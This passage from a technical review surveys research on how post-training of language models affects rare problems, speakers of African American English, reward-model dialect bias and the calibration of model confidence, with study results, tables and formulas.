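On average, training helped hard problems. The loss of coverage came from the 3% that the base model solved at least once in 128 tries but the tuned model never did. On these problems, the tuned model usually finished its reasoning normally but reached a wrong answer, and more than half its attempts gave the same wrong answer. In about half the cases, that answer was also the base model's most common mistake. Yang then gave one of the tuned models the opening of a correct solution to each of nine such problems. Even with the first 4,096 tokens, it reached the right answer in only 17% of attempts.

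These results complicate the winner-take-all account. A problem is at risk if the model rarely solves it before training, but the outcome seems to depend on whether the model's errors are concentrated on one wrong answer. Training may reinforce that answer, whereas the correct answer can still become the most common if the errors are scattered over many. The warfarin prompt is a case of concentrated errors, because its most likely wrong answer is the right answer to the plain question.

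### Evidence that reinforcement learning forgets less

Other researchers have concluded that reinforcement learning is less likely than SFT to damage a model's other abilities. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and tested them on other tasks, including mathematics and two safety benchmarks. The training tasks were following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. SFT used correct answers written by a larger Llama model, and reinforcement learning used GRPO. Each cell shows the change in accuracy on the training task, followed by the average change on the other tasks, in percentage points.

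| Trained on | Llama 8B, SFT | Llama 8B, GRPO | Qwen 7B, SFT | Qwen 7B, GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

SFT on Countdown also made the Llama model worse at ordinary conversation. Judges preferred its chat replies to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before training, 0.0% after SFT, and 42.0% after GRPO. Lowering the learning rate reduced the damage from SFT, but the model then learned the new task less well. These runs were deliberately narrow, whereas developers normally mix many kinds of examples during SFT, so SFT harms a released assistant less than it did here.

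The researchers tested which feature of reinforcement learning protects old abilities. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that lacks GRPO's comparison between samples, learned less but also forgot little. The remaining candidate was on-policy data, meaning answers written by the model being trained. SFT on correct answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting, but it caused little or none when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass.

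Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with many settings and no KL penalty. As reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task, scores on older benchmarks hardly changed. SFT could match the improvement only by losing older abilities.

They found that forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence from the base model to the tuned one on the new task's prompts. In a small experiment, they trained a network on pictures of digits and clothes, then on digits alone, and measured how well it still recognised the clothes. The KL divergence on digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker relationship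 in their runs, with a correlation of 0.52.

SFT can also limit forgetting. In the digit experiment, the network could name any digit that was even or odd as required, so many sets of labels were correct. Shenfeld and colleagues found the set closest to the network's existing answers. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

They also offer a proof that on-policy training converges to the correct policy closest to the original one. If that held in practice, any two correct answers would keep their original odds relative to each other, and no correct answer would disappear. But the proof treats training as a series of ideal steps that each keep only the correct answers and then fit the policy to them. Ordinary gradient ascent can change the odds. In the earlier example of a common and an unusual method for a maths problem, it turned odds of 15 to 1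 in favour of the common method into 145 to 1.

### One peak or two

These results fit Lambert's warning that reverse KL can preserve old knowledge better than forward KL. Chen, Razin and colleagues used a simulation with bell curves to explore when this happens. The target has an old peak at −3, which represents existing knowledge and holds 75% of the probability, and a new peak at 3.5, which represents the new task and holds the other 25%. They measured the policy's overlap with each peak on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared the losses once the overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9.

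In the first test, the policy was a single bell curve that started near the old peak and had to move or stretch to reach the new one. Forward KL, which corresponds to SFT, lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old peak, and reverse KL, which corresponds to reinforcement learning, lost 0.70. This fits the usual intuition that forward KL forgets less, although the gap is small.

The next policy had two bell curves, one near the old peak and another at 0.5, partway to the new peak. Training with reverse KL moved the second curve to the new peak and left the first largely intact. Training with forward KL reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.12 because it used samples only from the new peak, which shifted probability away from the first curve.

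A pretrained language model is probably more like the policy with two bells, since it already has many distinct behaviours. But when the second bell started four to six units from the new peak, instead of three, training with reverse KL also began to erase old behaviour. On-policy training seems to preserve old behaviour best when the model can already do something close to what the new task needs.

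### Why the verdicts differ

Both sides attribute their findings to on-policy sampling, in which a model learns from its own answers. This mostly strengthens answers that were already fairly likely, which keeps the model close to its starting point and protects its usual performance on other tasks. It also does little to strengthen correct answers that the model rarely produces.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side measured. Chen, Razin and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on other tasks, while Nguyen and colleagues found losses only when they allowed many attempts at each problem. Both results can hold for the same model. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 problems and a 1% chance of solving each of 40 others. Training raises the success rate to 80% on the first 60 and to 2% on 30 of the others, but lowers it to 0.01% on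 the remaining 10. Single-try accuracy rises from 30% to 49%, while Pass@256 falls from 97% to 90%. The 10 damaged problems account for the entire drop in Pass@256, but they lower single-try accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, which a test of forgetting would almost certainly miss.

Yang ran the closest thing to a direct test, training copies of one base model with SFT and with four versions of GRPO, then testing all of them on 3,000 new maths problems. With one try per problem, a typical GRPO model beat the base model by 23 percentage points, and the SFT model beat it by 12. With 4,096 tries per problem, the GRPO models solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the SFT model solved 24 more. The GRPO models' losses were small, and only one of the four showed a statistically reliable change from beating the base model to trailing it.

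The choice of measure can't explain all of the difference between the studies' results, because they also tested different kinds of prompts. Nguyen and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics, while the studies of forgetting tested tasks unlike the one they had trained on. According to the influence formula, an update should have more effect on prompts whose gradients overlap more with the training prompt's, and those are probably similar prompts. Neither study of forgetting measured coverage on its other tasks, so it's unknown whether GRPO reduced coverage there too.

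In an earlier study, from 2024, Kirk and colleagues reported that RLHF generalised better than SFT to new inputs but reduced the variety of answers.

### From maths problems to minority users

The mathematics experiments show that training on some prompts can make correct answers to other prompts less likely, but they provide much weaker evidence about which users this would affect.

A prompt can be rare without being hard. A headache question in African American English is no harder than the same question in Standard American English, and if a model already answers it well most of the time, the question would be among the winners under the winner-take-all account. Users are at greater risk when their prompt resembles a common one but needs a different answer. Such prompts are probably more like the nearby maths problems that Nguyen and colleagues tested than the unrelated tasks in the studies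 of forgetting. An assistant could handle these prompts badly and still score well on every standard benchmark.

Coverage also matters less to someone who asks once. If the chance of a correct answer falls from 1% to 0.01%, Pass@256 drops sharply, but that person would almost certainly have got a wrong answer anyway. A fall from 88% to 27%, as in the warfarin example, would be far more serious, and benchmark averages can hide it. The competition problem that went from 14 correct answers in 128 to none is a real case where someone asking once could lose a correct answer, though only about one time in nine.

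Answers in mathematics can also be checked reliably. A remedy such as SELF depends on detecting when the model has failed, so in a chat assistant whose reward model scores the majority's answer higher, it could reinforce the wrong answer for a minority user.

In the experiment closest to the situation of rare users, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues pretrained a small network on handwritten digits, with the most common digit appearing about 16 times as often as the rarest, then rewarded it for naming digits correctly. Reinforcement learning reduced coverage when its training data contained all digits equally or mostly the common ones. Coverage didn't fall in a network that hadn't been pretrained, and the more skewed the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. Part of the rare digits' disadvantage therefore came from pretraining, and training on all digits equally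 afterward wasn't enough to remove it. Training mostly on rare digits improved coverage at first, but when it went on too long, the network began to forget the common ones.

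## Speakers of nonstandard dialects

Speakers of African American English (AAE) should benefit from training on standard English prompts when the best answer is the same in both dialects, but they may benefit less than standard English speakers. A model can also give a dialect speaker good advice while treating the dialect as a mistake or a sign of low status.

### A gap that appeared during supervised fine-tuning

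Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested nine open 7-billion-parameter models: the base models Llama 2 and Mistral, and seven SFT and preference-tuned models built from them. The test used transcripts of a word-guessing game played by pairs of people from the United States, India or Nigeria. One player describes a secret word without using forbidden words. The model reads the transcript up to just before the partner guesses correctly, then has to name the word.

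The base models were about equally bad at this in all three dialects. Llama 2 got about 5% of the words and Mistral about 8%, and the gap between dialects was about one percentage point. SFT improved accuracy for every group, but most of all for Americans:

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral to Mistral SFT | +15.2 | +20.3 | +29.3 |
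| Mistral to OpenChat (also SFT) | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 |

Preference tuning changed much less. Zephyr, the DPO-tuned version of Mistral SFT, improved significantly in American English. Starling, made from OpenChat by reinforcement learning, showed no significant change in any dialect. Across the finished assistants, the gap reached 17.1 points.

Since SFT has a mass-covering loss, these results suggest that a mode-seeking objective was not the main cause, but they don't prove that SFT was. A model that guesses only 8% of the words correctly has little room to do worse for one group than for another, and SFT partly taught the model how to play. When Ryan and colleagues tested a chat version of Qwen1.5, for instance, its score at first dropped because it explained its guesses and hit the ten-token limit. SFT may therefore have exposed a difference in comprehension that pretraining had already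 produced. The three groups also had different conversations, so one group's hints may have been harder for anyone to follow, although the researchers kept only games that the human partner had won.

Results in other languages suggest that the effect of post-training depends on the training data. On a reading test in nine languages, post-training usually raised scores and never lowered them significantly, even though developers had intended most of these assistants for English. On a second test, which required copying the answer out of a passage, Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. About 13% of Tülu's SFT examples were in languages other than English, which its developers hadn't planned, while Zephyr's SFT data was 99.9% English. Tülu's data included 71 Bengali examples and Zephyr's included none. All four finished assistants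 did worse than their base models in Bengali on the second test.

Ryan and colleagues also tested whether an assistant picks up the bias of the reward model used to train it. They took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and used Starling's reward model to score the same answer with each of 181 countries filled in. The reward model ranked the United States above 99.4% of the other countries, and its ranking closely matched American opinion polls, with a correlation of 0.93 for a 2017 Gallup poll. But after training on that reward model, the assistant's ranking stayed close to that of the Mistral base model.

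The researchers' explanation is that questions like these probably didn't come up in preference tuning. This fits the RLHF objective, which includes rewards only for responses to prompts in the training distribution. By the same reasoning, a reward model's errors on AAE prompts can directly harm responses to them only if developers train on AAE prompts, though errors on other prompts could still affect those responses through shared weights.

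### The same problems in two dialects

A cleaner test gives a model the same problem in both dialects. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) did this with ReDial, a set of about 1,200 problems in programming, logic, arithmetic and planning that AAE speakers had rewritten from standard English. (A different Yang wrote the Pass@k study.) All eight models did worse on the AAE versions. The table shows their accuracy with step-by-step reasoning.

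| Model | Standard English | AAE | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | −3.4 |
| Qwen-3 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | −4.4 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | −1.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | −4.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | −5.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | −1.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | −4.2 |

A three-point loss is large compared with the number of mistakes a strong model makes. GPT-5.5 got 8.9% of the standard English problems wrong and 12.0% of the AAE ones, about a third more errors. Larger models don't reliably narrow the gap, which was smaller in the larger Llama and Gemma models but wider in the larger Qwen. Every model also showed a gap when asked to answer without reasoning.

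In a further test on nine smaller models, AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points on average. Yang compared this with other changes to the standard English text, including machine translation and deleting 15% of the characters at random, and none of them lowered accuracy by more than 1.23 points.

The deletions roughly doubled perplexity, a measure of how surprising each token is to a model, while AAE raised it by only about 65%. If unfamiliar text were the whole explanation, the deletions should have done more damage. Models may have learned from web text to continue AAE with less careful reasoning, though nobody has shown this. Or some of the rewritten problems may be slightly less precise than the originals. Yang used an embedding model, which turns a text's meaning into a vector, to check that matched texts were very similar. But that check used two other collections of AAE text, and it would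 hardly register a changed number in an arithmetic problem.

### AAE text in base models

Some differences in how models handle dialects exist before post-training. Yang measured the loss of nine base models on the text of the ReDial problems, and every model had a higher loss on African American English (AAE) than on standard English. The average gap was 0.56 natural-log units per token, so a typical standard English token was about 1.75 times as likely as a typical AAE one.

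Yang also measured the cosine similarity between gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Two different problems in standard English had an average similarity of 0.57. The standard and AAE versions of the same problem had a similarity of only 0.35, about the same as a problem and a copy missing 15% of its characters. Form apparently matters more than content when a base model learns to predict these texts.

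Yang's gradients are for predicting the words of the problem itself, which post-training normally leaves out of the loss. The gradients for the answers could overlap much more, so putting these figures into the influence formula could underestimate how much training on standard English prompts helps with AAE ones. The word-guessing results suggest considerable carry-over, since SFT raised accuracy on Nigerian English by 20 to 28 points even though the training data probably contained little of it.

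The way models split text into tokens doesn't seem to be the main problem either. AAE tweets needed only slightly more tokens per word than their standard English versions. When Yang split the input into single characters, the accuracy gap widened in five of the nine models and narrowed in four.

Yang concludes that the disadvantage accumulates at every step, from the tokeniser to the finished model. The measurements show a difference between dialects at each step, but differences in loss or gradients don't necessarily cause wrong answers. Yang trained no models, and acknowledges that the experiments therefore can't identify where in training the disparities arise. A shortage of AAE text could produce both the higher loss in base models and the lower scores in finished ones, even if no particular training objective contributed to either.

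### Do reward models misjudge AAE?

In another of Yang's experiments, ten reward models scored the correct answer to each problem, once after the standard English version and once after the AAE version. The average score was 0.43 higher after standard English for programming problems, but 0.08 higher after AAE for logic and 0.14 higher after AAE for planning, with no significant difference for arithmetic. Each model scored answers higher after standard English on some tasks and after AAE on others. All the average differences were small compared with the ordinary spread of scores.

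These gaps matter less for training than they may seem to, because RLHF compares answers to the same prompt. If a reward model scores every answer to an AAE programming question 0.43 lower, the best policy stays the same. The greater danger is a reward model that ranks the answers to an AAE prompt in the wrong order.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time in standard English and 45% of the time in AAE, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If the reward model scores the two answers 0.1 apart, the formula for the optimal policy gives these chances of a correct answer:

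| Prompt and reward | Before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard English, correct answer scores higher | 60% | 80% | almost 100% |
| AAE, correct answer scores higher | 45% | 69% | almost 100% |
| AAE, wrong answer scores higher | 45% | 23% | almost 0 |

Strong optimisation closes the gap between the dialects when the reward is sound, but it widens a 15-point gap to nearly 100 points when the reward ranks responses in the wrong order.

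In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) measured how often reward models rank a worse answer above a better one. They used RewardBench, a standard set of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer, without its programming questions. They converted the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE) using ten grammar rules and ten spelling rules that AAE speakers had checked in earlier work. All 17 reward models ranked the better answer first less often in AAE, with drops of 1 to 7 percentage points and an average of 4. When someone asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model ranked a refusal above an answer that gave out a PIN. It reversed that ranking when the exchange was in AAE.

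If optimisation were strong enough for the policy to follow the reward model's ranking every time, four extra mistakes per hundred would cause AAE users to lose about four points of accuracy on prompts like these. There are two reasons to expect a smaller loss. First, this test used AAE for both prompts and answers, but assistants nearly always reply to AAE in standard English, so the reward model would rarely have to judge AAE answers. Second, AAE prompts are scarce in preference data. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li et al., 2026) found signs of nonstandard dialects in 0.81% of the prompts used for OLMo 2's preference tuning and 0.64% of those used for Tülu 3's.

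Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models score answers lower for being in AAE. On the converted RewardBench answers, all 17 models scored standard English higher than AAE, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. This held even when the prompt was in AAE, so training on these rewards would push an assistant toward answering everyone in standard English.

But the result was different for human-written text. On pairs of AAE texts and their human translations into standard English, six reward models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no clear difference. The texts were mostly social media posts, scored without a prompt, so this isn't a fair test of how the models score chat answers. Still, it suggests that the earlier penalty on AAE was partly for the odd style that twenty conversion rules gave to an assistant's answers. Mire and colleagues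 call for AAE speakers to write preference data, which would settle the question.

### Replies in standard English

Kou and colleagues followed ten open model families through each released stage of post-training to see when the models stop adapting to the way a user writes. They wrote each of 287 requests in standard American English, in six other varieties, including AAE, British English and Singlish (Colloquial Singapore English), and in a more formal and a more informal style. They then compared each model's replies across the versions, ignoring words copied from the request. A convergence ratio of 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means they didn't differ at all.

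For OLMo 2 7B, convergence to British spelling was 0.171 in the base model, 0.120 after SFT, 0.058 after DPO and 0.060 after RLVR. Convergence to an informal style fell from 0.413 in the base model to 0.009 after DPO. Even the base model hardly mirrored AAE (0.022), and SFT reduced this convergence to about zero, which left almost nothing for preference tuning to remove.

The model could still write in AAE. When a prompt asked for a reply in the user's variety, OLMo 2 7B used AAE features at 57% of the rate found in real AAE text, compared with 1% by default. Some of the experiments on viewpoints also found that models had a narrow default but could still be steered away from it.

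Equal replies can hide unequal training, so Kou and colleagues also looked at what each update favoured. They paired two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety ($y_v$) and one in standard English ($y_s$), and measured how much DPO changed each reply's log-probability per token. Call this change $\Delta$, and let $x_v$ and $x_s$ be the same request in the two varieties. The "matching bonus" is

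$$\big[\Delta(x_v,y_v)-\Delta(x_v,y_s)\big]-\big[\Delta(x_s,y_v)-\Delta(x_s,y_s)\big].$$

The bonus is positive if the update favoured the dialect reply more for a dialect speaker than for a standard English speaker. For AAE, it was negative in nine of the ten families. In OLMo 2 7B it was −0.018 per token, which lowers the odds of the matching reply by a factor of about six over 100 tokens. This penalty was mostly absent for British and Australian spelling. After an adjustment for length and for how likely each reply already was, DPO favoured matching these spellings over matching AAE and Singlish in all ten families.

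The evidence for that last contrast is weaker than "all ten" suggests. Kou and colleagues chose this test after registering their plans. The test they had registered gave a positive result in nine families, but the result was statistically clear in only two. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the contrast was reversed before the adjustment. The contrast also isn't specific to DPO, because the SFT update showed the same pattern and the base model already matched prestigious varieties more than stigmatised ones.

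A mode-seeking objective has no built-in preference for standard English. In *DiaLLM* (2026), which rewarded dialect features, these features generally became more common as training went on. Kou and colleagues also raised convergence using DPO, but only after increasing dialect examples to a third of the data, and the model then also used some dialect with users who wrote in standard English.

Replying in standard English may not harm anyone. Mire and colleagues cite an experiment by Finch and colleagues (2025) in which speakers of African American English (AAE) rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Someone asking about a headache may want correct advice and not care whether it sounds like them. Dialect matters more when a model continues or edits someone's own writing.

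### Continuing a text written in AAE

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines this second case. The researchers collected 17,479 tweets in African American English (AAE), had Google's Gemini translate each one into standard English, and split both versions into an opening and a continuation. They tested which continuation six instruction-tuned open models preferred. After the AAE opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

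After an AAE opening, standard English continuations were on average more predictable than AAE ones for all six models. The results were less uniform when the researchers asked the models to choose between the two. Phi-4 chose standard English 60% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 (a distilled 32-billion-parameter version) was close to 50%, and Gemma-3 chose AAE 63% of the time. On a smaller test set from the same tweets, though, Gemma-3 chose AAE only 43% of the time, so this measure may not be very stable. In every model, the preference for standard English was strongest with negative concord, as in "ain't nobody".

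The paper's experiments don't fully support its title. The models chose between continuations and were not asked to edit a user's text. Gemini wrote the standard English continuations, while the AAE ones came from real tweets, and language models can probably predict another model's tidier writing more easily. The study also included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training created the preference.

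In a second test, the models labelled each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. To reduce the effect of translation errors, the researchers had Gemini translate the standard English version back into AAE and kept only the tweets where a model gave both AAE versions the same label. On these tweets, Gemma-3 still gave the standard English version a different label 13% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 48% of the time. Much of Llama's figure is probably noise, because it also often changed its label between the two AAE versions. After this filter, a model that labelled at random would give the standard English version a different label two times in three.

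The researchers propose a remedy that needs no retraining, called activation steering. As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers known as a hidden state. The researchers averaged the difference between the hidden states for AAE and standard English versions of the same openings, which gave one "dialect direction" $\hat v_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. They then corrupted the input at the AAE features and restored one hidden state at a time, to find the four layers where restoring it did most to bring back a preference for AAE continuations. While the model runs, they add the direction to the hidden state $h_\ell$ at those layers:

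$$h'_\ell=h_\ell+s\,w_\ell\,\hat v_\ell.$$

Here $s$ sets the overall strength, and $w_\ell$ is larger for layers that mattered more in the restoration test.

Steering raised the share of AAE continuations chosen after AAE openings by 18 to 24 percentage points in every model (from 39% to 58% in Phi-4, for example). Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on matching continuations raised it by only 6 to 12 points. After standard English openings, the models' choices shifted by less than 3 points, and scores on general knowledge and arithmetic tests hardly changed. Three AAE speakers compared continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which were steered. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the unsteered one 10% of the time. They also flagged the steered text as exaggerated less often than the unsteered text.

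The success of such a simple change suggests that these models could still continue a text in AAE but didn't do so by default. Even with steering, though, they chose standard English after an AAE opening between a third and half of the time.

### Prejudice that post-training leaves in place

A model can reply politely to an AAE speaker and still judge that person unfairly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models matched texts in AAE and standard English and asked for judgments about the writers without mentioning race. The models judged the AAE writers less favourably on employability and criminality. This covert prejudice remained in models trained with human feedback, even where that training had reduced openly racist statements.

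Preference tuning is poorly suited to removing this kind of bias because raters compare two answers to the same prompt, while the bias lies in how answers differ between prompts. Raters can mark down an openly racist answer. But if an assistant suggests jobs as a cleaner or a cook to someone who writes in AAE, each suggestion may look reasonable by itself, and the rater can't know that the assistant would have suggested office jobs if the same person had written in standard English.

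Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, studied when social biases form. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, mainly from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families, including runs with different random seeds and different pretraining data. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one or two words, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and measured how often a model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability.

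In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the bias rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining, as the model was acquiring basic language skills. It then stayed roughly level through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Biases were stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the pretraining text, which suggests models learn them as ordinary word associations. Post-training shifted individual biases a little. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and by 10% in Qwen2.5, but fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. The preference for racial stereotypes fell slightly in all three.

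Yahia and colleagues also copied internal activations from base models into their post-trained versions, and vice versa. The copied activations restored the bias about as well as a model's own did, so post-training had apparently left the underlying representation unchanged. However, these tests measure the probability of given sentences, which a post-trained assistant might rarely produce itself. They also concern stereotypes about named groups, not dialect. The results are consistent with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that prejudice can persist even when a model's behaviour improves, but they don't test it directly.

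Pretraining data may include text written by earlier assistants. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) argues that models trained on the output of other models will gradually lose rare words and grammatical forms, because each generation produces them less often than the last. Some of the evidence comes from experiments by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, in which machine translation systems overproduced the masculine French word *président* at the expense of the feminine *présidente* and never produced the feminine plural *présidentes*.

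If assistants answer everyone in standard English and their answers fill the web, the share of AAE in future training data could shrink in the same way. Vanmassenhove presents this argument in a position paper and does not estimate how fast dialect features are disappearing. The outcome would depend on how much model-written text developers train on and whether they try to keep human writing in dialect. The translation systems lost rare forms without any reward-based fine-tuning, so this feedback loop could occur even without a mode-seeking objective.

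### How much mode-seeking objectives can explain

Mode-seeking objectives seem to explain little of the gap in answer accuracy that researchers have measured stage by stage. In the word-guessing game, SFT alone widened OpenChat's gap between American and Indian English by 16 points, nearly as large as the largest gap Ryan and colleagues found in any finished assistant. The reinforcement learning that followed made no significant difference.

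That evidence comes from small models released in 2023, and from a task on which the base models performed too poorly for any gap to show. Yang's results show that a gap persists in much stronger models, but not which training stage produced it. Running ReDial's paired problems on every released checkpoint of an open family such as Olmo 3 could identify the stage with fairly little compute. Heavier reinforcement learning could have narrowed or widened the gap. Dialect doesn't affect a checker that compares a final number with the known answer, so RLVR that included AAE prompts should narrow the gap in mathematics. A reward model that misranks answers to AAE prompts could widen it in ordinary conversation, but none of these studies trained a policy on such a reward model and then measured its answers to AAE speakers.

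DPO's share of the loss of dialect features in replies varies by dialect. In OLMo 2 7B, DPO accounts for a little over half of the total loss of British spelling, and SFT for the rest. DPO accounts for almost none of the loss of AAE, because the base model rarely mirrored AAE and SFT removed what little there was. DPO's negative matching bonus for AAE may still make the standard English default harder to change.

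## Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Users can cope with a less accurate assistant if it shows when it is unsure. The man on warfarin might check an answer with a pharmacist if the assistant sounds unsure, but he has little reason to if it sounds certain. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Post-training often damages calibration, partly because many reward signals depend only on whether an answer is correct.

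### Rewarding only correct answers

Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model can't tell the cases apart. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer, so the average penalty is lowest when A gets exactly 60%. A checker that returns 1 or 0 has a different effect. If the policy gives A with probability $q$, its average reward is

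$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q=1$. Copying the 60–40 split earns 0.52, while always answering A earns 0.6. The best policy therefore gives A every time, and its sampling frequency no longer reveals that A is right only 60% of the time. A KL penalty softens this. If the reference model gives A 60% of the time, the optimal policy gives it 92% of the time at β = 0.1 and practically always at β = 0.01.

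If a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being right, most users would want it to answer A every time, and it could still express the 60% in another way. Researchers can read a model's confidence from its token probabilities, which works well when the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens, so researchers may sample many answers, group them by meaning and take the share of the largest group, or ask the model to state a percentage. A policy that always answers A looks 100% confident by token probability and by agreement among samples, but it could still add "I'm about 60% sure". A reward for correctness alone neither encourages nor discourages adding this, since a right answer earns 1 whatever percentage comes with it.

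### Good averages can hide a group

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's $n$ answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the differences:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. An ECE of 0 is perfect, and 0.2 means that confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average.

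A model can have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) and still mislead a minority of users. Suppose it assigns 90% confidence to every answer. It is right 92% of the time on common cases, which make up 95% of the total, and 52% of the time on the rare 5%. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.90, so its ECE is 0. Measured separately, the ECE is 0.02 for common cases and 0.38 for rare ones. Users in the rare group who rely on the stated confidence would expect about 10% of answers to be wrong, when 48% are.

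Multicalibration, an idea that *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) credits to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, rules this out by requiring calibration within every group on a chosen list. In a simple version, for each group $g$ and each confidence level $v$,

$$\big|\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=v,\;x\in g)-v\big|\le\alpha,$$

where α is a small tolerance. The groups may overlap, as when a Yoruba speaker asks a medical question. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about academic citations, yet perfectly calibrated overall. That paper defines groups by the prompt and the answer, so this kind of multicalibration doesn't cover hidden context.

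ECE also doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 30% of the time and always assigns 30% confidence has an ECE of 0, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust. Researchers measure this separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

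### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provided an early and influential comparison of GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. It plotted the probability the model gave to each option on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, against how often that option was right. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the post-trained model was much less so. Both versions scored about the same on a set of exams, so post-training seems to have changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge.

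Newer models show the same pattern. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), ECE on a harder version of MMLU rose from 0.04 for the base version of Gemma-3-27B to 0.48 for the instruction-tuned version, while accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.45.

These comparisons treat post-training as a single step, but Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why the training objective should matter. If a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer for questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by making that answer less likely. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss, and they argue that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. The argument depends on the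 log-probability loss used in both pretraining and SFT, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR.

In more than 650 evaluations, researchers sampled 50 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even small ones, while many post-trained models were overconfident. The clearest evidence about the effect of different training stages comes from three versions of Mistral-7B. The base and SFT versions were fairly well calibrated, and the DPO version was much worse.

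Poor calibration can have causes other than mode-seeking objectives. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step through maths problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but only a modest share of their samples gave it. The theory assumes that each kind of question makes up a reasonable share of the pretraining data, so it doesn't imply that a base model is calibrated for a very small group.

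Preference training can also distort the confidence that models state in words. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. SFT models used a range of scores, while versions trained further with reinforcement learning or DPO mostly gave high ones. To find out why, the researchers attached random confidence scores to answers from RewardBench. When two copies of an answer differed only in that score, reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with high confidence, even if the answer was bad. Training on such a reward model teaches the policy to express high confidence.

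One of their remedies retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On GSM8K, this lowered a Llama model's ECE by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary RLHF. But the labels for "good" and "bad" come from existing preference data. If raters or reward models misjudge answers to a minority's prompts, this remedy would teach the model to be confident in the wrong answers.

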